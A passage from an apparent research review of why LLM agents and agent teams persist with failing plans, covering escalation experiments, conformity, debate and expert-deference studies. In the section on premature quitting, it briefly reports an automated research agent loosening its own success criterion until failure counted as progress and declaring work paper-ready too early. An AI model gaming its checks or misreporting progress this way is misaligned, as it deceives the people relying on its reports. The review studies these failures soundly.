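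Runs sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. On 21 of the 94 questions that Mehta and Datta could analyse, at least 60% of the runs gave the same answer, but at most a fifth were correct. Hidden-state similarity averaged 0.93 on these questions and 0.90 on those the model usually got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten runs of one model have the same training and often find the same documents, so all ten can misread them in the same way.

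Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent at step three to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy was about the same (90.8% and 90.2%). With no added instruction, accuracy was 92.3%. None of this directly shows an agent persisting against the evidence, since Mehta and Datta did not observe any run rejecting a correction.

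### Giving up after one bad result

Agents in long research projects have also made the opposite mistake of giving up too early. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system whose agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. When a first experiment had a negative result, the system would conclude that the idea was infeasible and stop. Sometimes it gave up less openly, by declaring a project ready for a paper before the key experiments were finished.

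When a first experiment fails, an experienced researcher would first suspect a bug. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being sound, and that first experiments fail 80% of the time for sound ideas and always for unsound ones. After one failure, the chance that the idea is sound falls only from 30% to about 26%, or 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70). One negative result should therefore barely change the decision, unless further tests require so many resources that the idea was hardly worth trying.

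The same system also persisted too long. When an approach gave mediocre results, it kept training with the same features, algorithm and settings until a human ordered it to explore alternatives. Sun and colleagues attribute both behaviours to a lack of motivation. They report no rates or controlled comparison, so we can't tell which mistake is more common or whether their explanation is right. The difference may come from the results, since a clear failure gives an agent an occasion to stop and a mediocre score does not.

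### Passing the question and failing the task

In the textbook question, the model is told that the project is failing and makes a single decision. In a long task, the agent has to notice the failure, recognize that it counts against the plan, and then act differently. It can fail at any of these steps even if it places no value on past spending.

One cause is the agent's own transcript. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, and late in a task most of those examples are the agent's earlier actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents copy their previous responses, and that in identical situations they do so more strongly when the transcript is longer. This would fit Xiao and Yu's results, since an agent whose transcript is full of searches about the organising committee would be more likely to run another, regardless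 of who ran the earlier ones.

Missing feedback has a different effect. The agent carries on because it doesn't know that its plan is failing. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an agent submits a job that should take five hours and sets an alarm for five hours later. The program crashes after five seconds, but the agent finds out only when the alarm goes off. In another, an algorithm keeps failing and the system loosens its definition of success until a tracking error of five metres counts as acceptable, so the agent treats its failure as progress.

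Agents also repeat actions that have just failed. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) studied agents doing 104 tasks on live websites. With the model gpt-5-nano, 34.2% of actions changed nothing on the page, and 10.4% of failures came from performing the same action more than three times. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), programming agents in long conversations reread files and repeat failed tool calls.

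Molinaro and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5.4 played another of their games through a web browser. The player chooses a potion and guesses its recipe, and the flask immediately shows whether the guess was right. GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potions and ingredients whether or not they had worked. It might have had trouble reading the screen. Sunk costs are an unlikely explanation, because it had invested almost nothing in each guess.

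Asking an agent to reconsider a failing plan can help. Aghzal and colleagues prompted agents that had failed at part of a task to judge whether the plan could still be saved, and the agents then revised or replaced it. One round of this substantially improved gpt-5-nano's success rate, although the extra attempts may account for some of the gain.

A test in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) suggests that an agent's persistence can come from the software around the model as much as from the model itself. The paper describes a game-playing agent whose commitments are stored outside the model. The agent never abandoned its plan when this store was switched on, but abandoned it almost every time when the store was off. The test covered one game with three runs per condition, and the plan was not a failing one.

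These causes call for different remedies. Telling an agent to ignore sunk costs should help only if past investment affects its decision. An agent that repeats the behavior in its transcript may need a shorter transcript, and one that waits five hours for a crashed job needs an earlier check on the job's status.

They also affect what counts as a fair baseline for a team. The lone agent should have the same evidence and surrounding program as the team's members, and ideally a transcript of similar length. If four agents divide a long job, each may have a shorter transcript than one agent doing all the work. The team might then change course sooner for that reason alone, regardless of who is in charge.

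## Peers and a leader compared on a failing investment

In 2025, Barkett and colleagues directly tested whether equals or a leader persist longer by having agents make an investment, see it fail and decide whether to add to it. This was the third of their four studies, which included 6,500 trials in total. Every agent was o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that April. Pairs of equal agents added to the failing investment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% for pairs in which one agent decided and the other advised.

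This is weaker support for giving one agent the final say than it first appears, because the study lacks the comparisons that could show whether earlier investment caused the persistence, and some of its figures contradict one another. The studies of single agents are the nearest thing to a baseline, so they come first here.

### One agent as investor and as adviser

Study 1 gave a single agent Staw's task 2,000 times. In half of the trials, the agent had made the first choice itself, and in the other half a predecessor had. On average, the division that had received the first investment got these amounts of the new $20 million:

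| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini reinvested 72% after good results and 23% after bad ones, whereas Staw's responsible participants reinvested more after bad results than after good ones. Having made the first choice had little effect on the agent, and it reduced escalation when results were bad: the agent gave a failing division about $530,000 less if it had chosen that division itself.

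That small difference may come from a warning rather than from responsibility. Staw had his responsible participants write their names on the case materials. Barkett and colleagues instead told the responsible agent that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. The agent with a predecessor got no such warning, which could be why it gave slightly more money to the failing division.

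The answers also varied very little. After bad results, the agent never gave more than $8 million to a division it had chosen, and the standard deviation was $0.88 million. But these were five hundred answers to one case, and o4-mini might respond differently to another. Still, the result fits Bose's finding that past spending had almost no effect on another OpenAI model.

In Study 2, the agent was a consultant to a vice president (VP) who had made the first investment alone. The VP now planned either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one, and asked the agent for advice. Each combination of results and plan had 500 trials.

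| Results so far | The VP's plan | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Move the money | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0.0% |
| Bad | Move the money | 12.6% |

If "support" means agreeing with the VP, o4-mini usually advised leaving a division that was recovering and seldom advised leaving one that was failing. This would be a strange reversal of what it did with its own money in Study 1. Perhaps the column records how often the agent favoured the division funded first. That would explain three of the rows but not the 5.6%, which would need to be high.

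Barkett and colleagues add the four rows together and report that the agent supported escalation in 520 of 2,000 cases (26%). But in 492 of those 520 cases, the VP had proposed moving the money away, which is the opposite of escalation. Only the third row tests whether the agent would endorse putting more money into a failing division, and the agent never did so in 500 trials. This result agrees with Study 1, but it is weak support because the other rows are so hard to interpret.

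### A character with a lot to lose

In Study 4, a lone agent invested heavily in a failing division. The agent played a vice president of finance who had championed that division for over two decades and now saw it declining while the other division gained momentum. The character's stock options depended on the failing division, and the prompt also included threats to the character's job and reputation, a divorce and a child's college fees. The agent had $50 million to divide between the two divisions. It gave the failing one 69% on average, and at least 60% in 1,949 of the 2,000 trials.

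Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split and had no control group of agents given the same figures but no personal history. The stock options alone give the character a financial motive to support the division. The prompt also told the agent to weigh its choice as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned for its reputation, so o4-mini may have just acted out the role it was given.

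The spread of answers is odd too. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the trials landed on each of these values. They correspond to about $32.3 million and $41.8 million, which are surprisingly unround amounts for hundreds of separate trials to settle on. The amounts may come from figures in the prompt or from the way a program extracted the answers, and the 2,000 trials may contain far fewer distinct decisions.

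In Study 4, the same model gave a failing division 23% of the money with one prompt and 69% with another, with no second agent involved. A difference between two kinds of team could likewise come from the wording of their prompts.

### Two agents and three rounds of messages

In all 500 trials of Study 3, the pair of agents was responsible for a first investment that had bad results. The agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the final decision. In one condition, they learned that they were peers who would decide jointly. In the other, one agent was the VP and sole decision-maker, and the other was an assistant who could only advise.

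| Pair | Escalated | Did not escalate | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers | 249 | 2 | 99.2% |
| VP and adviser | 115 | 134 | 46.2% |
| All pairs | 364 | 136 | 72.8% |

A strength of the design is that both kinds of pair could exchange messages for the same number of rounds, whereas in the comparison by Muralidharan and colleagues, communication changed along with authority. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap of 53 percentage points, which has a margin of error of about 6 points if the trials were independent.

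The rule for joint decisions could account for part of the gap. Barkett and colleagues do not explain what happened when peers disagreed. If any disagreement meant reinvesting, the pair would leave the failing division only when both peers wanted to. If the peers also judged independently, and each favoured escalating as often as the VP did (46.2%), both would want to leave in 28.9% of trials (0.538²) and the pair would escalate in the other 71.1%. This effect resembles the entrapment that Kameda and Sugimori found in human groups bound by unanimity, but 71.1% is still well below the observed 99.2%. Something in the peer prompt or the conversation must also have moved the agents towards reinvesting, unless the two conditions differed in some unreported way.

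The conversation could have done this even if neither agent made a good case. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired agents with different attitudes to risk in a repeated joint decision task. The agents moved towards their partners' choices, as people do, but showed little sign of responding to each other's concessions. If o4-mini behaved similarly, a proposal to reinvest could have won because one peer gave way to the other. The final allocations alone don't show which peer made the proposal or which changed position.

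### Checking the numbers

Barkett and colleagues tested the difference between the two kinds of pair with a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the kind of pair made no difference. The counts in the table above exactly reproduce their statistic of 174.77 with Yates's correction, a standard adjustment for two-by-two tables, and give 177.4 without it.

The explanation of the statistic wrongly gives the expected number of escalation cases as about 68 in each condition. That is the expected number of pairs that did not escalate. Since 364 of the 500 pairs escalated, the expected number of escalation cases is 364 × 249/500, or about 181, for the VP pairs and about 183 for the peers. The error does not affect the test.

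A more serious problem is that the results table gives inconsistent figures for the average share of money allocated to Consumer Products: 0.462 for VP pairs, 0.992 for peers and 0.487 overall. The two conditions were almost the same size, so their averages would imply an overall average of about 0.728. Both averages match the escalation rates to three decimal places, so somebody probably copied those rates into the wrong column.

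The overall figure of 0.487 looks genuine because it agrees with other numbers. The standard deviation of the share was 0.369. The difference between the two divisions' allocations, ignoring which got more, averaged $12.70 million with a standard deviation of $7.54 million. If *s* is the share given to Consumer Products, the difference in a trial is 20 × (2*s* − 1), in millions of dollars. The average squared difference can therefore be calculated in two ways:

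- From the shares: 400 × [(2 × 0.487 − 1)² + 4 × 0.369²] = **218.1**
- From the differences: 12.70² + 7.54² = **218.1**

So the pairs usually put most of the money into one division, but not always the same one. With differences this large, the average share could be near one half only if at least about 150 pairs gave more to Consumer Products and at least about 165 gave more to Industrial Products. Only 136 pairs did not escalate, which is fewer than either group. If escalating meant giving the failing division the larger share, the failing division must have varied between trials.

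Barkett and colleagues never define escalation for Study 3, and the comparison with Study 1's lone agent depends on the definition. If escalation meant giving the failing division more than half of the new money, the lone agent's rate would be 0%, because it never did this with a division it had chosen. Both kinds of pair would then have persisted more than the lone agent, and the VP pairs would look safe only by comparison with the peers. If escalation meant giving the failing division any money at all, nearly every lone agent escalated too. The peers' 99.2% would then be unremarkable, and the result needing explanation would be that so many VPs gave nothing.

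The paper's discussion is also inconsistent about Study 3. It groups the study with Studies 1 and 2 as examples of rational decisions, in which agents systematically took money out of weak divisions, and contrasts all three with Study 4. Shortly afterwards, it describes the peers' near-universal escalation as perhaps the most worrying result. Study 3 should not be listed as an example of systematic withdrawal, because 72.8% of its pairs escalated.

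### Commitment or a fixed preference

Even if the counts are right, they do not show that earlier investment made the peers persist. The peers may have preferred one division throughout, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggested about human decision-makers. If two peers favour Consumer Products whatever the results, they will fund it, see it do badly and fund it again. Study 3 would count this as escalation, even though the pair would have made the same choice with no earlier investment.

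If escalation means favouring the failing division, the allocations show that the 500 pairs did not all share a single preference. The 251 peer pairs could still have had a common preference, or a preference could have formed early in each conversation and then not changed. Three further conditions would help to separate these explanations from commitment.

Having some pairs inherit the investment from a predecessor could distinguish commitment from a fixed preference. If commitment drives the result, pairs should put less into a failing division when a predecessor chose it than when they chose it themselves. If a fixed preference drives it, they should favour the same division whoever funded it first. The predecessor's choice would have to be random, so that some pairs inherit the division they like and others the one they don't.

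Giving some pairs good results would show whether pairs invest more in their first choice after bad results, as Staw found people do, or ignore the results and invest, say, 80% either way. This comparison would require reporting amounts of money as well as rates, since a rate of 99.2% has almost no room to rise.

**One agent with the same rounds.** Barkett and colleagues designed Study 3 partly because escalation might need longer engagement than a single decision. But they added the second agent and the extra rounds together. A further test could have a lone agent write three rounds of notes before deciding, since it might persuade itself to reinvest just as two peers do. Comparing it with the pairs would show what the second agent contributes.

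A full experiment would cross three arrangements (peers, a VP with an adviser, and a lone agent with the same rounds) with two histories and two kinds of result. Study 3 included only two of these twelve conditions. At 250 trials per condition, the full experiment would need 3,000 trials, half as many as the other three studies used. It would also have to keep the agents' job titles the same throughout, because "VP" and "assistant" may suggest different attitudes as well as different powers.

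Other researchers could settle some of these questions by examining the original conversations. A footnote in the paper links to the experiments, analysis and results, but it seems that no public repository can be found, and nobody seems to have published a replication of Study 3. Later experiments cover only parts of the question. Xiao and Yu tested single agents that had reached dead ends, while Agachan and colleagues compared flat and hierarchical teams on writing reports, not on managing a failing investment.

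The result is therefore a hypothesis worth testing, but it is too weak to guide the choice of an authority structure. Barkett and colleagues caution that results from one model in two-agent teams may not apply to other systems. A team of five can split into a majority and a minority, which a pair cannot.

### Simulated groups of foreign-policy advisers

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated participants respond to an experiment as people do, using larger groups of equals and groups with leaders. The human results came from Joshua Kertzer and colleagues' 2022 study of foreign-policy decisions, in which neither discussion among peers nor consultation with advisers significantly reduced individuals' biases.

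Zhu and colleagues recreated 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader, using a GPT-4o agent for each participant. Every agent had a persona based on a real person's survey answers. In each round, all the agents read the same chat history and either wrote a message or passed. Afterwards, each recorded a private answer. The group's decision was the leader's answer if it had a leader and the median answer otherwise.

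The groups faced three problems, each designed to reveal a different bias:

- **Risk and framing.** A policy will either save 200 of 600 people for certain or offer a one-third chance of saving everyone. Do groups take the gamble more often when the same outcomes are described as deaths?
- **Hostile intent.** A ship sinks in unclear circumstances. Do groups think a rival state is more likely to have meant it if people died?
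- **The author of a proposal.** Do groups rate the same trade proposal lower when it comes from a rival?

The first bias appeared in people and agents under both structures. For the second, deaths made people in groups of equals more suspicious but had no significant effect on agents in such groups. For the third, the estimated effects on people and agents were in opposite directions in groups with leaders, although the human effect was not significant. The effects had the same direction in the other five comparisons.

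These comparisons do not show which structure is less biased, because Zhu and colleagues compared people with agents only within each structure. They point out that comparing the structures would need a separate test. An effect could be significant in one kind of group and not in the other even if the difference between the two were due to chance.

The transcripts suggest how authority might matter. In the examples Zhu and colleagues examined, agents seldom abandoned a position they had stated. In one group of five equals, four agents initially favoured saving 200 people for certain and one favoured the gamble. The group ended seven rounds later with the same split. The dissenter kept suggesting ways to make the gamble safer, and the others grew more impatient to finish.

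If no agent changes its answer, the rule for combining answers determines the outcome. When four agents prefer the certain option and one prefers the gamble, a majority or median rule selects the certain option, a unanimity rule produces no decision, and a leader chooses whichever option it prefers. By the same logic, if four of the five agents wanted to continue a failing plan, a vote would never stop it, while a leader drawn at random would stop it one time in five. Such a leader would also sometimes stop a sound plan that the other four supported.

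The leaders were no easier to persuade than the other agents. In one group, the leader favoured a Chinese trade proposal from the start, while the advisers distrusted it and pointed to China's record on intellectual property. Over eleven rounds, the advisers persuaded the group to add staged commitments, US-led oversight and automatic penalties. The final plan was much tougher, but the leader's view had hardly changed, and the leader expressed stronger support than any adviser. Zhu and colleagues conclude that leaders seldom adjusted their judgements in response to advice. They base this on selected transcripts and give no rate, so it is weak evidence of how often leaders changed their minds.

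Some of this stubbornness may have come from the prompts, which told agents to stay in character and to remain consistent with their persona and earlier messages. An agent that obeys will defend its first position even if it hears a good objection. Programmers who give agents strong personalities to create variety could therefore make them harder to correct.

Agents can agree at the end of a discussion without having persuaded one another. On the questions about hostile intent and the trade proposal, the agents' final answers varied less within groups than people's did. In one of the groups judging the sinking ship, all five agents urged caution in their first messages because they had read the scenario the same way, focusing on the phrase "without further information" and giving the deaths little weight. On the gamble, where their personas gave them different attitudes to risk, the agents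 disagreed more in their final answers than people did. These comparisons cover only about half of the eligible groups, because many had at least one agent whose final answer could not be coded.

None of the three problems involved an earlier investment or bad news about an ongoing plan, so they provide no direct evidence on persistence, but they do help interpret Study 3. If o4-mini agents held their positions as firmly as these GPT-4o agents seem to have done, combining two views could not alone have raised escalation from 46.2% to 99.2%. Either the peers changed one another's positions during discussion, or the peer prompt changed their initial positions. Asking each agent privately for its choice before the first message and after the last would show which happened.

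## How peers come to agree on a wrong course

In a flat group, each agent usually answers on its own, reads the others' answers, keeps or revises its own, and then votes or carries on talking until everyone agrees. The agents may all start with the same mistake, pick one up from each other, or keep one after somebody has pointed it out.

Most experiments on these steps measure accuracy on questions with a known answer, and no agent in them has invested in a plan. They still matter for persistence because a group deciding whether to stop goes through the same steps, and an agent with bad news has to change the others' minds during them.

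### Shared errors and the vote

Majority voting corrects fewer mistakes when the agents err on the same plans. Suppose each of five agents wrongly wants to continue a failing plan 30% of the time:

- If they err independently, the group errs when at least three of them do, with probability 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = **16%**.
- If they always err together, the rate stays at **30%**.
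- If they judge as one on half the plans and independently on the rest, the rate is halfway between, about **23%**.

A shared error is a mistake that several agents make for the same reason, such as having the same underlying model. Copies of one model can share nearly all their errors. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, and all five gave the same answer to 79% of them. A single copy was right 75.1% of the time and the majority 76.2%. If the copies' errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on at most about 10% of questions, not 24%. In terms of the example above, the copies judged as one more than 90% of the time. Hao and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero, which makes the copies more alike than they need to be.

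Different models also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more, as did pairs of more accurate models. A team of the best models from five companies may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

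These figures measure whether wrong votes go to the same answer. Suppose two of five agents choose the right one of four options. If the other three choose among the wrong options at random, all three agree only one time in nine, and otherwise the right answer wins or ties. The more the three tend towards the same mistake, the more often they outvote the other two. A choice between continuing and stopping has only one wrong answer, so the wrong votes cannot split.

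### How opinions move

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from research on human social networks, gives a formula for what happens once agents read each other's answers:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = λ Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ xⱼ*(*t*) + (1 − λ) *xᵢ*(0)

Here *xᵢ*(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion after *t* rounds, such as the probability it gives that the plan should continue. The weight *wᵢⱼ* is how much agent *i* counts agent *j*'s opinion, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how open the agents are to influence. At λ = 0 they never change their first opinions, and at λ = 1 they no longer use those opinions directly after the first round.

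This example adds a fifth member to the shop team. Four agents put the probability that the rewrite should continue at 0.80, and the tester, who has measured the waiting times, puts it at 0.10. If everyone weighs all five opinions equally, the average is 0.66. With λ = 0.8, the tester's estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.55. The last column shows the results if everyone instead gives the tester 60% of the weight.

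| | First opinion | After discussion, equal weights | After discussion, tester has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Each of the other four | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Votes to continue | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With equal weights, averaging turns a 4–1 vote for the rewrite into a unanimous one, although nobody has learned anything in its favour. Further rounds change nothing, because the average stays at 0.66. The formula has no term for the tester's measurement, so the measurement can stop the rewrite only if it leads the others to give the tester more weight. The tester would need about 54% of the weight to change the other four votes.

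*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) argues that this model describes how LLM agents deliberate, with weights that vary from question to question. Each agent's final opinion is then a weighted average of the group's first opinions, so no agent can end up outside the group's starting range. If all five agents start above 0.5, discussion cannot lead any of them to vote to stop.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that agents do sometimes leave that range. Their explanation is that each agent also has a hidden internal belief, *bᵢ*, which keeps pulling on its stated opinion:

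*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *xᵢ*(*t*) − α Σⱼ [*xᵢ*(*t*) − *xⱼ*(*t*)] − βᵢ [*xᵢ*(*t*) − *bᵢ*]

The α term draws the agent towards the agents it hears from, and the βᵢ term draws it towards the hidden belief. Suppose five agents all state 0.60 but have a hidden belief of 0.90, and β is 0.34, about the average strength Pokharel and Dantu estimated. After five rounds, all five state 0.86. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they would stay at 0.60.

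In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, three copies of a model diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms over five rounds, each reading one neighbour's answer. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, some agent's probability for the right disease rose at least 0.10 above every agent's first estimate. This happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. Because a formula with more adjustable numbers will always fit old data better, Pokharel and Dantu also tested their formula for the agents' changes of opinion on runs not used to fit it. It explained 44% of the variation for Llama, compared with about 5% for simpler formulas. It did no better than the simpler formulas for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss.

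The hidden belief therefore has good support in one model out of three. Pokharel and Dantu inferred it from what the agents wrote and did not look for it inside the model. It also need not be correct, since Llama's groups reached the right diagnosis least often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for the other two. If agents had such a belief in favour of a failing plan, their confidence could rise every round without any evidence that the plan was working. This is a guess, because the agents in this study had no plan to carry out and received no new evidence between rounds.

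### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers may be conforming, that is, moving towards an answer because others hold it and not because of new evidence. Their reasons may also have persuaded it, or it may have answered differently the second time anyway. Hao and colleagues separated these possibilities using the 1,040 questions that had a full set of answers and on which their five GPT-4o copies disagreed. Starting each time from its own first answer, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

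The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only the others' choices, which Hao and colleagues count as conformity. Another 487 answers changed to a peer's answer only when the copy also saw reasons, which is the closest result here to persuasion.

| What it took to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
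|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Of the 2,436 answers that changed after the copies saw their peers' choices, only 960 qualified as conformity. A study without the control might have counted all 2,436. Even the 960 were not necessarily blind conformity, because an answer from a peer that is usually right is a kind of evidence. The rates also depend on the model. Reconsidering alone changed 12% of answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% of those from Qwen3-Plus.

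Persuasion did no better than conformity. When copies changed their answers only after seeing reasons, they went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies exchanged reasons or reconsidered alone, but exchanging reasons used 57% more text.

Bad reasons can also persuade. Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. It adopted the answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78% with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% with a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to sway, adopting the answer 20%, 12% and 37% of the time in the same three conditions. The generic text seems to have made it less likely to adopt the answer.

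A single correct peer had little effect. When Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right, the agent answered correctly 6% of the time when none were, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. The shop tester is in the same position as the single correct peer.

Telling agents to think for themselves does not help much either. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction in the fifth of cases where agents were most likely to switch to a peer's answer. The agents made fewer good switches as well as fewer bad ones, and accuracy did not improve.

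These results concern accuracy, but the same three-way comparison could show how much conformity, persuasion and second thoughts each contributed to the 99.2% escalation rate among the peer agents in Barkett and colleagues' study.

### Debate against a second attempt alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, with bigger groups and smaller models. Ten copies of a model answered either college-level questions or arithmetic problems with large numbers over three rounds. Between rounds, each copy in the debates read the other nine's answers and reasoning, while each copy in the control saw only its own previous answer. The most common answer then became the group's.

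| Model and test | Right after debate | Right after working alone | Agreement after debate | Agreement after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, college | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, college | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
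| Ministral-3-8B, college | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Debate never outperformed working alone, though both of the differences between the two for Llama could be due to chance. For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points without making the group more accurate, so seeing such a group converge is no reason to trust it more.

On arithmetic, Ministral copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers, but they did not settle on a common wrong answer. After debate, at least one copy still had the right answer to 53% of the problems, but the group chose it for only 21%. Bertalanič and Fortuna report similar losses on the college questions, but these are weaker evidence because ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

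Debate looks much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Teams of three or four agents solved puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and one may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time. The share of correct solutions rose from 17% before the discussion to 69% after it on puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. But Wu and colleagues compared answers before and after debate, and agents that worked through the characters one by one on their own might have improved as well.

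In the same experiment, agents that began in a wrong majority ended up with the right answer 34% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for GPT-5 mini, and, in one team, 4% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents that began in a right majority kept the right answer over 97% of the time. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but it contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

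Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, but their result resembles lock-in, where a team ends with the answer or plan it favoured at the start, whatever its members said in between. A stronger model helped, but a second full pass of discussion made no significant difference.

### Averaging instead of deferring

In the shop example, the tester could change the result of the vote only if the others gave its opinion most of the weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents give an expert that much weight in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. A team of four agents ranked either 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea, or four candidates for student president. One agent received all the information needed for a correct ranking. The team discussed the task for four rounds and then voted.

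When the team did not know who the expert was, its error exceeded the expert's own by 79% on the moon task, 56% on the sea task and 99% on the election task. When prompts designed to make the team defer told it who the expert was, the gaps were 82%, 59% and 74%. So the agents mostly failed to use the expert even when they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest that peers can settle on a wrong answer by compromising with the expert instead of deferring. In one discussion of the moon task, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side in heated suits. Another agent praised this argument but then proposed putting the unit eighth as a compromise. On the moon and election tasks, teams whose members proposed more compromises did worse relative to the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose members deferred did better.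 The sea task showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors, since teams may also compromise more when they find a task hard.

The agents in those tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger and more varied models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks.

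| Test | Best single model | Team not told who the expert was | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that on these tests the uninformed teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the scores in the last column, which assume a perfect choice of member for every question. Compared with the best single model, the uninformed teams were clearly worse only on MATH-500, and the informed teams were usually better. These results are much milder than the paper's title suggests, although real teams rarely know in advance who is strongest on each question.

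Averaging can also help a team. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's ranking was barely worse. The shop table shows how averaging can produce both results. Suppose the rewrite is sound and the fifth agent is a saboteur that says 0.10. With equal weights, all five still vote to continue, which is now the right decision. Averaging limits any single agent's influence, whether that agent is a saboteur or the only one who is right. To resist sabotage without overriding a correct dissenter, the other agents have to check the lone agent's evidence, which in the shop means running the measurement again.

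A compromise between plans can be worse than either plan. With the figures given earlier, finishing the rewrite was worth −1.5 and switching to the database repair was worth +2.5. Suppose the team agrees to do both, the two succeed or fail independently, and the gain of 15 is counted only once even if both succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 79%, and the combined cost is 14, so the compromise is worth 0.79 × 15 − 14 = −2.15. The tester has persuaded the team to take the database seriously, but the team is worse off than if it had ignored the finding and only finished the rewrite. Pappu and colleagues' teams ranked items and answered questions, so whether agents split their resources this way is still untested.

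### Larger groups

When agents' views are weighted equally, one agent has a fifth of the influence in a group of five and a ninth in a group of nine. As this predicts, Pappu and colleagues found that teams with a single expert fell further behind that expert on all three ranking tasks as they grew from two to four to eight agents.

Wu and colleagues found that bigger teams were more accurate, but they went from three agents to four by adding their strongest one. The two results are compatible, since an extra agent helps if it knows more than the rest and weakens the expert's influence if it knows less.

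*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups in a game with no right answer. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated groups of up to thousands of agents.

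With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", a single agent had no initial preference, but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand every time. Luck in the first few meetings decides the outcome in a small group, but it evens out in a large one, where a slight bias in how the model reacts to its history decides instead. With some models and words, this bias led groups to a word that a single agent had initially disfavoured.

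The game suggests that the behaviour of one agent or a small trial team may not predict that of a large team, though it doesn't measure accuracy or persistence. If agents' reactions to each other slightly favour carrying on with a plan, a large flat group might carry on nearly every time, and running the group again would not help.

### Evidence scattered among the members

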